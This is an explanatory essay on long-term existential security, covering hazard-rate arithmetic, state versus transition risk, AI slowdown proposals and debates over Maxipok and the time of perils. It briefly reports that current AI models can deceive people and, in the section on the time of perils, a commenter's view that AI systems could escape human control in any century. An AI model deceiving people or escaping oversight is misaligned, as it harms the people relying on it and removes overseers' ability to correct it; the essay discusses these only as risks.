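# Long-term safety beyond surviving the next danger: which stable futures still allow growth

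## What it means for a civilisation to be stable while technology keeps changing

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Existential risk means either a threat that could cause such a catastrophe or the probability that one occurs. Most people who work on existential risk try to prevent a particular disaster, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. Even if they succeeded, new technologies would keep arriving, and from time to time one would change who can do what, including who can cause great harm. A technological transition is a period of such change, and a civilisation that gets through one will probably meet another.

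A stable state is an arrangement of society that keeps existential risk low through these later transitions. The society can still change a great deal in other ways, and most people would want it to, since a safe world where knowledge, wealth and settlement had stopped growing would be a poor sort of success.

### Stagnation as a form of failure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential catastrophes by their relation to "technological maturity", meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses and recovers repeatedly, or levels off. In *flawed realisation*, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismal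 and beyond repair. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich world run by machines with no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants who no longer belonged to our species would still count.

Permanent stagnation is the class that matters most for the link between safety and growth. Bostrom's example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change, perhaps with surveillance and drugs so effective that nobody can overthrow it. Even if people lived under it in peace for a million years, it would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because it would prevent the vastly more and better lives that mature technology could support. A civilisation that cannot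 leave Earth will also die out when the brightening sun makes the planet uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years from now. Bostrom's idea of success therefore includes growth, but only up to a point, because a civilisation that could quickly develop a technology already counts as mature, even if it never chooses to do so.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves objects to defining existential catastrophe as a loss of "potential" if potential means the best future still possible. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still open, yet something terrible has plainly happened. Greaves prefers to call an event an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the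 sum of each possible future's value weighted by its probability. This definition counts the dictatorship as a catastrophe, but it is harder to apply to a slow plateau, which may not happen on any particular date. Greaves remarks that settling another planet is naturally an event, but never settling one is not.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner define catastrophe more narrowly than Bostrom does, counting only extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. A comfortable plateau is a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but counts as survival under theirs, so a "probability of survival" based on one definition cannot simply be used for the other.

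### The arithmetic of survival

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Actuaries use the same quantity for people, and Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, carries it over to the species. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk, and the probability of surviving follows from it:

S = exp(−cumulative risk)

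Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, so it can exceed one. If the chance of catastrophe is one in six per century, the hazard rate is about 0.18 per century. Over ten centuries, the cumulative risk is 1.82 and the probability of survival is exp(−1.82), or about 0.16, which matches (5/6)^10. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that over unlimited time, the probability of survival is above zero only if the cumulative risk is finite.

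Any constant risk, however small, fails that condition because the same amount added forever grows without limit. The table shows five patterns of risk, with each century's outcome treated as independent of the others.

| Risk of catastrophe per century | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6, constant | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | 0 |
| 1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
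| 1 in 6, then 1 in 7, 1 in 8 and so on | 33% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 in 6, halving every century | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth every century | 94% | 90% | 90% |

A risk of one in six that halves every century leaves much better long-run prospects than a constant risk of 1% per century, although the first century is almost seventeen times as dangerous. Nearly all of the danger lies in the first few centuries, after which the survival curve is almost flat. If the risk instead runs 1 in 6, 1 in 7, 1 in 8 and so on, it still falls every century, but catastrophe is certain eventually because the risk falls too slowly for its sum over all centuries to be finite. Sandberg states that indefinite survival is possible if the risk decreases fast enough.

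Because the universe will not support life for ever, a civilisation might last out the available time without its risk falling, if a constant hazard were small enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes give humanity a hazard below 1 in 870,000 per year. At exactly that rate, the chance of lasting a million years would be about 32%, and the chance of lasting the billion years for which Earth may stay habitable would be practically zero. A 90% chance of lasting a billion years requires a constant hazard of roughly one in ten billion per year.

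Nobody could establish such a figure with confidence. Bostrom explains that when someone calculates that a disaster is extremely improbable, the chance of a hidden mistake in the analysis may be far larger than the calculated probability. Even if a civilisation's risk really were one in ten billion, it would have trouble knowing that.

The same arithmetic applies to individual technological transitions, so odds that look excellent for one can be too low for a long series. A civilisation with a 95% chance of getting through each transition has about a 36% chance of getting through twenty. At 99% each, the chance rises to about 82%. For a 90% chance of getting through all twenty, it would need about 99.5% each time.

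These figures assume that the risk in each transition is independent of the others, which is probably too pessimistic. Institutions that cope with one dangerous technology may cope with the next. Suppose a civilisation is equally likely to be careful, with a 99.9% chance of passing each transition, or careless, with a 90% chance, and nobody knows which. Its chance of passing the first transition is close to 95%, but its chance of passing all twenty is about 55%, compared with 36% if the transitions were independent. Long-run survival then depends mostly on whether the civilisation is careful or careless.

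### Risk from staying and risk from moving

A state risk comes from being at a given level of technology and grows with the time spent there, while a transition risk comes from developing or adopting something new, however long that takes. The reference entry *State vs. step risk* (2024), which uses "step" for transition, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which, without any means of deflection, is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Its clearest example of a transition risk is the arrival of advanced AI. On a graph of the chance of survival over time, a state risk is a steady downward slope and a transition risk is a single vertical drop.

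With a state risk, there is always some reason to hurry, because each year of exposure adds to the total risk. With a transition risk, delay does not in itself change the risk, but it helps if people use the time to prepare and harms if it makes the eventual step more abrupt. Sandberg adds a mixed case, in which a dangerous step would lower the state risk afterwards. It is then better to take the step early, as long as haste does not make it more dangerous.

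*State vs. step risk* associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity, and infers that most existential risk comes from transitions. The association is loose, since humans make nuclear arsenals, which threaten the world every year they exist. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons or dangerous viruses as part of the state of technology. They reserve the term "transition risk" for cases such as a frontier virology laboratory or the building of an AI whose effect is immediate and unknown. One technology can carry both kinds of risk. For example, the first experiments with a new class of pathogen are a one-time risk, but once thousands of people can make that pathogen, the risk recurs every day.

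Halting all new technology would therefore not make a civilisation safe. It would end transition risk, but the existing state risk would continue indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that stagnation is no longer perfectly safe once any risky technology exists, contrary to the assumption in some earlier economic models.

### Security as a place and as a course

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the name "existential security" to the desired condition, in which existential risk "is low and stays low". *Existential security* (2022), a short reference entry, divides the work of reaching it into two tasks. The first, which Ord calls preserving humanity's potential, is to deal with the most pressing dangers. The second, which Ord calls protecting that potential, is to build lasting safeguards so that later dangers never become so pressing.

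Ord's aim is to keep the total risk over the whole future small, since no society could reduce it to zero. The last row of the table above is Ord's illustration of this. Ord doesn't think each century would have to try harder than the one before. Better understanding of the dangers, or an institution that manages them well, keeps lowering risk long after the initial effort, and there may eventually be no dangerous discoveries left to make. These are reasons the hazard could fall, but they are not evidence that it will.

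In Fitch's interview with Ord about his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord says that humanity cannot learn to manage existential risk by trial and error, because it could not recover from the first error. But he concedes that institutions that took to heart the rule of never failing once might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in another way, without anyone noticing. In Bostrom's scheme, this excess of caution would lead to a plateau.

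In 2013 Bostrom put more emphasis on movement by distinguishing a sustainable state, in which humanity could remain for some time, from a sustainable trajectory, a course of development with a high probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket on the launch pad is in a fairly sustainable state, since it could stand for years before the weather destroyed it, and a rocket in space could coast almost for ever. In mid-air, though, it is burning through a limited supply of fuel. The crew could cut fuel consumption until the rocket just hovered, which would keep it up for longer, but it would fall when the tank emptied. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity.

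The rocket comparison is a good argument against assuming that whatever prolongs the present condition must be safe, but it is a weaker guide to what to do instead. Engineers know that a rocket can coast in space and can calculate the thrust it needs to get there, whereas Bostrom admits that the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution. The idea that civilisation could reach a similarly stable state rests on three expectations about a technologically mature civilisation: it would have many self-sustaining colonies, so that no disaster on one planet could end it; few dangerous technologies left to discover; and superintelligent advice. These expectations are plausible, but they are guesses because nobody has observed such a civilisation.

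Bostrom wants humanity to gain knowledge and judgement, the ability to coordinate worldwide, and technological power, without corrupting its values. The order in which it gains these may matter, since some capabilities could be fatal to a civilisation that acquires them before it has the insight and coordination to handle them.

Ord and Bostrom agree on most of this, and both aim for a low cumulative risk. They differ in emphasis over when safety comes. In Ord's sequence, humanity first becomes secure, then reflects at length on what to do, and only after that sets out to realise its full potential. In Bostrom's picture, much of the security comes later, with technological maturity itself.

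### Three grades of target

People who speak of "getting through" or "making it" may have any of three targets in mind.

The least demanding kind of stability is surviving the present danger. This may seem enough to someone who holds the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through this period. Without that hypothesis, survival secures only one century or one transition, and the table shows that this has little value if the next is just as dangerous.

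A more demanding target is to minimise existential risk over all time. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, expresses this as maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts stagnation as one such catastrophe, so this target already requires a good deal of growth. It does not specify which of the acceptable futures comes about.

The most demanding target is a future that is secure, growing and good. It includes what philosophers call trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. Many of these would come through lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or shares of power become effectively permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which minimising existential risk makes the future worse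 in expectation. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction this century by forming a strong world government. That government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Someone who considered only existential risk would choose the world government, even though it leaves 95% of the future's value in expectation and refusing it leaves 99%.

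People disagree about how far a future that merely avoids catastrophe would fall short of a good one. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) supposes an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 2% of the best feasible value, while removing the whole shortfall in quality would gain 72%. This result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If surviving futures were on average 90% as good as they could be, removing the risk would gain more (18%) than removing the shortfall (8%). Forethought also grants that quality is probably harder to influence than survival.

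Any proposed target needs an explanation of what keeps it stable. That might be a singleton, a world order with one highest-level decision-maker able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. It might instead be a favourable offence-defence balance, meaning that attacking is hard compared with protecting against attack at a given level of technology. For example, the world is safe partly because atomic bombs happen to need rare and expensive fissile material. Either mechanism has to keep working when a technology appears that its designers did not foresee.

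We also need to ask separately whether a stable civilisation permits growth in knowledge, wealth and settlement. A government could let people grow richer from existing technology while forbidding research, or allow research while keeping everyone on one planet.

Extinction would be an unmistakable failure, but people might not recognise a plateau or a bad lock-in. Greaves, for example, describes a dictatorship that has already become permanent, though its subjects don't know this and still hope it will end.

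## Getting through the present danger and no further

Many people think surviving the present danger must come first, though hardly anyone offers it as a full account of success. In 2026, the danger these people most often have in mind is advanced AI.

### Ending the acute risk period

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, aims to end what it calls the "acute risk period". This is the time when somebody could destroy the world soon after working out how to build an AI with general abilities at or above human level.

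One early idea was to use AI itself to end the period of danger. Researchers would make a system reliable enough for a single limited task that would stop anyone else from building a fatal AI. Humanity would then have time to choose its future. Making such a system safe looked far easier than making an AI that people could trust to work out what humanity would want and then bring it about.

MIRI (2024) concluded that research was moving far too slowly to prevent disaster. It considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments made an international effort to suspend work on the most advanced systems. The first objective listed in its strategy update that year was for major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until humanity understood the subject much better.

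Many people inside the AI companies want something milder. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter. The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that society has "the option to buy time", but they do not ask for an immediate one. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

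Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also signed, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can act as agents and deceive people. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He thus treats advanced AI as a transition risk, where delay helps only if people use the time to prepare.

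In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei instead proposed legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI. Under this limit, a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

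In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027, for every improved model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
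| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The group estimates from its model that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These delays fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Amodei also proposes giving government the power to block dangerous training, which might add more time.

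Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little. If making the risk very small takes many years, the slowdown would have to last longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 km/h.

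These people disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, which nobody knows. If it takes a few months more than the companies would otherwise have, a waiting period may be enough. If it takes decades, governments would have to enforce a halt for that long, and the minimal target would become a project of world governance.

Neither approach would limit growth much at first. Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast" under pacing, and a halt to smarter-than-human AI would let other research continue. But a long halt could prevent a great deal of growth if most later discoveries would have come from AI.

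### Reasons to aim no higher

The obvious argument for a minimal target is urgency. Later problems can usually wait, but if a danger could end everything within a few years, good institutions for the twenty-third century will be useless unless someone deals with the danger first.

People also agree more easily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as a good future. The signers of the July letter work for fierce competitors. MIRI, Amodei and Lifland all want to avoid losing control of AI, although they disagree about the remedy. But the agreement is limited. Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and the governments of those states would not call that a disaster.

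Minimalists can also argue that later generations will be better equipped to deal with later problems. Those generations will probably know more and be richer, and they may have the help of advanced AI. They might take time for a long reflection on what humanity should do. Trying to settle these questions now could easily lead to a mistake that nobody could undo.

This last argument depends on the prediction that later generations will be so much better equipped than we are that their own dangers stay small, even though their technology will be more powerful than ours. If that prediction is wrong, they will face another emergency, and surviving the present one will be worth much less.

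### What surviving this century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model due to Ord. It assumes that each century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of catastrophe, r. It also assumes that every catastrophe is extinction, so nothing of value follows. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is therefore

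V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four times the value of one century, and at a risk of 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Suppose somebody can remove a fraction f of this century's risk, reducing it from r to (1 − f)r, but cannot affect any later century. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for the century itself and a future worth v(1 − r)/r after that, which together make v/r. The action raises the probability of getting this by fr, so its value is

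fr × v/r = fv

The value of eliminating this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. At 20% risk, surviving the century is worth 5v, and eliminating the risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 100%, which adds 1v. At 2% risk, surviving is worth 50v, but the chance rises only from 98% to 100%, which also adds 1v. When the risk is higher, eliminating it raises the chance of survival more, but humanity can expect a shorter future afterwards.

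The case for reducing high risks looks weaker still if we compare equal absolute reductions. Taking one percentage point off a risk of 20% adds 0.05v, while taking one point off a risk of 2% adds 0.5v. Surprisingly, Thorstad concludes that, on these assumptions, people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to think reducing it is enormously valuable.

Longer-lasting protection helps less than one might expect. Eliminating all risk for ten centuries, before it returns to its old level, adds only 10v. Permanently halving a 20% risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 9v, a gain of 5v. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every century forever would add only 45v.

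These are still large amounts by ordinary standards. Reducing this century's risk by one hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%, is worth about one year of everybody's life. Thorstad accepts that such work may be quite valuable, but argues against the stronger claim that even a tiny reduction in risk is worth astronomically more than anything else people could do. In the simple model, reducing this century's risk by a trillionth of its level is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

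The result changes if there is a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but only 0.01% in every century after it. The future beyond this century is then worth 9,999v to those who reach it, so surviving the century is worth 10,000v in all. Eliminating this century's risk adds 0.2 × 10,000v, or 2,000v. In the simple model, where the risk stays at 20% in every later century, it adds only 1v.

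The dangerous period also has to be short. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value of eliminating this century's risk, in multiples of v, if the risk in each remaining century of the dangerous period is 20%.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 83 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
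| 0.01% | 2,000 | 820 | 269 | 30 | 1.0 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend and a long, happy life should follow, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Most of the claimed value of surviving now therefore lies in a safe period afterwards, which the minimal target does nothing to bring about. Dealing with AI alone would also leave this century's other dangers in place. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Matthew Rendall (2024) grants that humanity would have to reduce all the risks, not just one.

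### How much depends on constant value

The gain from abolishing risk this century depends heavily on the assumption that every century has the same value. Future centuries could have more people living longer and better lives. If value rises in a straight line, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, abolishing a 20% risk this century adds 5v. If value rises with the square of time, abolishing the risk adds 45v. If value rises with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, abolishing the risk adds 605v.

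Rapid growth can therefore make survival very valuable even without a time of perils. Thorstad replies that reducing risk is still less valuable when the risk is high. With linear growth, for example, eliminating this century's risk adds 500v if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 5v if it is 20%. The growth also has to begin soon, since a civilisation with a 20% risk per century has only an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries.

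Exponential growth has a more drastic effect. If value rose by at least 25% per century for ever, the expected total would be infinite even with a constant 20% risk per century. Thorstad finds such growth implausible, because income per person growing at 2.1% a year would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Being a million times richer also doesn't make someone a million times better off.

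These are good objections to endless growth, but limited growth can also change the result. Suppose every century after this one is worth 1,000v and the risk stays at 20%. Surviving this century is then worth about 4,000v, and eliminating this century's risk adds about 800v. The figure of 1v holds only if later centuries are no better than this one.

The assumption that every catastrophe is extinction matters less to the argument about later risk, but it hides some important differences between worlds that survive. A world that survives under a permanent dictatorship would count as a full success in the model in every century.

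### Whether the time of perils is real

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage such technology.

One explanation, which Ord takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad finds this too vague and tries to make it more precise. Suppose humanity became wiser by uniting, so that decisions served everyone and not just one nation. A country with 5% of the world's people would then consider the safety of twenty times as many people. India and China, which each have more than 15%, would consider less than seven times as many. Thorstad infers that reducing existential risk would seem at most twenty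 times as important to countries of these sizes, whereas the risk has to fall two-thousandfold in the example above.

This calculation probably underestimates what unity could do. Rivals can fail to prevent a disaster they all want to avoid, because each is afraid to act alone. The signatories of the July letter describe AI development in much this way. In such a case, a binding agreement could remove the danger even if nobody cared about it more than before.

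Thorstad also considers whether governments could become more patient. Some have appointed commissioners or tried citizens' assemblies to protect future generations. But voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are, and Thorstad doubts that such reforms could lead to great sacrifices for the distant future.

Thorstad takes more seriously the economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, but doubts that it applies to risks from technology. Thorstad thinks settling space is even less likely to end the time of perils soon. It would mainly protect against natural disasters. Ord puts the existential risk from these at about one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks combined. Colonists on Mars might not escape an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI.

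Thorstad's most important omission is AI. A footnote mentions the argument that AI could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but leaves it for another occasion. Readers debated this decision under Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter, Larks, objected that AI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Another, titotal, defended the omission, arguing that one paper cannot settle everything and that the idea that a godlike AI will fix everything forever is unproven. Larks replied that Thorstad could have stopped after showing how much depends on the hypothesis, but went on to write as if it were false.

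Larks is right that Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space cannot refute a hypothesis that people hold for a different reason. But the value of surviving this century still depends on what happens afterward. If AI is what makes the later centuries safe, surviving this century is very valuable because of what AI does next, and a minimalist needs some grounds for expecting AI to do that.

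Jeremy Gillen offered such grounds in the same discussion, arguing that an AI aligned with human interests should permanently reduce other existential risks, and that people today can influence whether one is built. Titotal thought it wishful to expect all risks to fall almost to zero permanently, and noted that permanently halving a 20% risk raises the value of the future only from 4v to 9v.

Wei Dai questioned that sum's assumption that the risk would stay at 10% per century forever. Once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, no new invention will surprise it, and it can build defences against every known danger. The risk would stay high only if some threat had no defence, or if the defence cost more than anyone would pay. Dai put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

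Dai gives a good reason to expect risk to fall eventually, but Thorstad's argument also depends on how soon it falls. If humanity needs ten dangerous centuries to reach that level of technology, the table gives 269v instead of 2,000v. AI that automates research might shorten the wait considerably, but it might also add a lasting danger. Gerald Monroe, another commenter, argued that AI systems could escape human control in any century, as long as humans remain much less intelligent than the systems they are trying to control. AI would then be a state risk as well as a transition risk, and safely building the first powerful system would not end the danger.

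Survival can still be worth far more than 1v to someone who is unsure about the time of perils. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to the time of perils in the first example, with 20% risk this century and 0.01% afterwards, and otherwise expects 20% risk forever. Abolishing this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 2,000v + 0.9 × 1v, or about 201v. To bring this value close to 1v, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is very unlikely, but he claims only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

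With the same probabilities, removing a tenth of this century's risk adds about 20v. Raising the probability of safety in later centuries from 10% to 11% adds about 80v.

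## Maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all time

Maxipok is the rule of maximising the probability that no existential catastrophe ever happens, so a disaster in the year 5000 counts as much as one next year. Someone who follows it cannot stop once the present danger has passed, as someone who wants only to survive that danger can. Under this rule, it can make sense to accept slightly more risk this century in return for much less afterwards.

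### Safety before speed

The rule grew out of an argument about delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives humanity gives up by waiting to settle other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom supposed that advanced technology could get 10^42 computer operations per second out of each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a mind, Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans. With ten billion of them around each star, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

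Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters far more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while what people do today could change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of its expected value, and so does an extra percentage point of existential risk. Bostrom therefore reckoned that cutting the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

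These calculations count only the lost time. Waiting also exposes a civilisation to state risk, which can do far more harm. If waiting carried a risk of one in six per century, five and a half extra years would add a percentage point of risk. Even at 1 in 870,000 per year, the upper limit for natural dangers, 8,700 years would add as much. The ten-million-year figure therefore shows how little timing matters in itself, and is not a reason to wait that long. Someone who follows Maxipok may still want to hurry, but only because waiting adds risk.

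The rule allows growth to be delayed for a very long time. Humanity has to reach technological maturity eventually, but in 2013 Bostrom called even a delay of several million years "brief". He used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from settling space late, but later writers often use it for the loss if humanity never settles space at all, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out.

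The argument depends on caring about people who may never exist. Bostrom also considered someone who cares only about people alive now and those who will exist anyway. For them, extinction would be bad mainly because it would take about 40 years from each living person's life. That would be a terrible disaster, but roughly comparable with world poverty, hunger and disease. If people alive today have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the wealth of a spacefaring civilisation, someone with this view also has a reason to want technology soon, since anyone who dies of old age first will miss it. They would have to weigh deaths from ageing against the risk of extinction.

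Ten years later, Bostrom made the case with smaller numbers. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives lie ahead even without space travel. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom based Maxipok on such estimates, but called it a rule of thumb because morality has other aims too. Maxipok differs from the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction altogether, so a person who planned only for the worst case would assume it was coming and enjoy the time left instead of trying to reduce the risk.

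In these calculations, risk means the total risk over all time. If later centuries will stay dangerous, removing this century's danger hardly lowers that total, so a follower of Maxipok should worry mainly about later centuries.

### Beckstead's objection and the two-part formula

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that the distant future matters most but denied that this settles the case for reducing existential risk. *Astronomical Waste* shows that safety matters far more than speed, but it does not compare safety with improving the future if humanity survives. Humanity could waste its potential if people live worse lives than they might have, as well as if too few people live. Beckstead concluded that people should judge an action by how it changes humanity's whole course of development. Preventing extinction would change that course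 enormously, but smaller changes are also possible. The United States Constitution, for example, could easily have been different, and it is now hard to amend. Slightly improving the whole future would do much less good than preventing extinction, but it might be much easier.

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi developed this objection in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Let x be the action somebody is considering and b the baseline, in which they simply waste their time or money. If a future after a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value is P times K, and the gain from acting is

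PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe occurs. Followers of Maxipok consider only the first term.

The strong world government in the earlier example removes a 1% risk of extinction from terrorism but makes the future 5% less valuable, so Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95Kb. The first term is a gain of 0.01Kb and the second a loss of 0.05Kb, for a net loss of 0.04Kb. The government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

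The example limits the danger to one century but makes the loss of value permanent. If terrorists instead posed a 1% risk in every century without the government, humanity would have about a 94% chance of lasting six centuries without it. If most of the future's value lies after that, giving up 5% of it for safety would be better than accepting the risk. The example is therefore a good objection to accepting permanent harm for temporary protection, but a weaker one when the protection is permanent.

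Under the version of Maxipok that MacAskill and Assadi reject, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that comes close to the greatest possible overall gain must come nearly as close to the greatest possible gain from lowering existential risk. "Close" might mean 90% of the maximum, and "nearly as close" 88%. Refusing the world government is a counterexample because it is the better choice but does nothing to lower existential risk.

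### Whether surviving futures are nearly all alike

Maxipok would still be right if K hardly ever changed. MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption this requires Dichotomy. It holds that likely futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other extremely good, and that nothing people do can move a future outside them. The second term of the formula is then always close to zero, so only P is left to improve. They quote Bostrom's reply to Beckstead, which relied on something similar. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best course over time.

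One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that civilisations may converge on the good. A society above some moral threshold might find its way to the best arrangement, much as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape. MacAskill and Assadi describe a case where this might not happen. An immortal dictator who controls the world might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The future would then depend on what the dictator happened to want.

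The best argument for convergence is based on how very rich people would spend their money. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + ky, where x is what they spend on themselves, y is what they spend on moral causes, and k is a small number. An extra dollar adds about 1/x if they spend it on themselves and k if they give it to moral causes, so once x reaches 1/k they will give away every further dollar. If k is one millionth, they will spend only the first million dollars on themselves. With a trillion dollars, they would give away 99.9999% of it, although they care very little about morality. Future people may be rich enough that even those with only a weak wish to do good would devote most of their resources to it.

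MacAskill and Assadi reply that people may also want other things without limit. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand for wealth has no limit. People who spend their fortunes on moral causes may also be wrong about morality, and could, for example, build endless temples to a favoured god.

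A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the article, suggested that people who want to do whatever is right will tend to agree once they share their evidence. People with fixed causes would not, since no evidence will settle a dispute between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows. The argument gives a good reason to think open-minded people will tend to agree, but they could all be wrong, and people who are not open-minded may hold much of the power.

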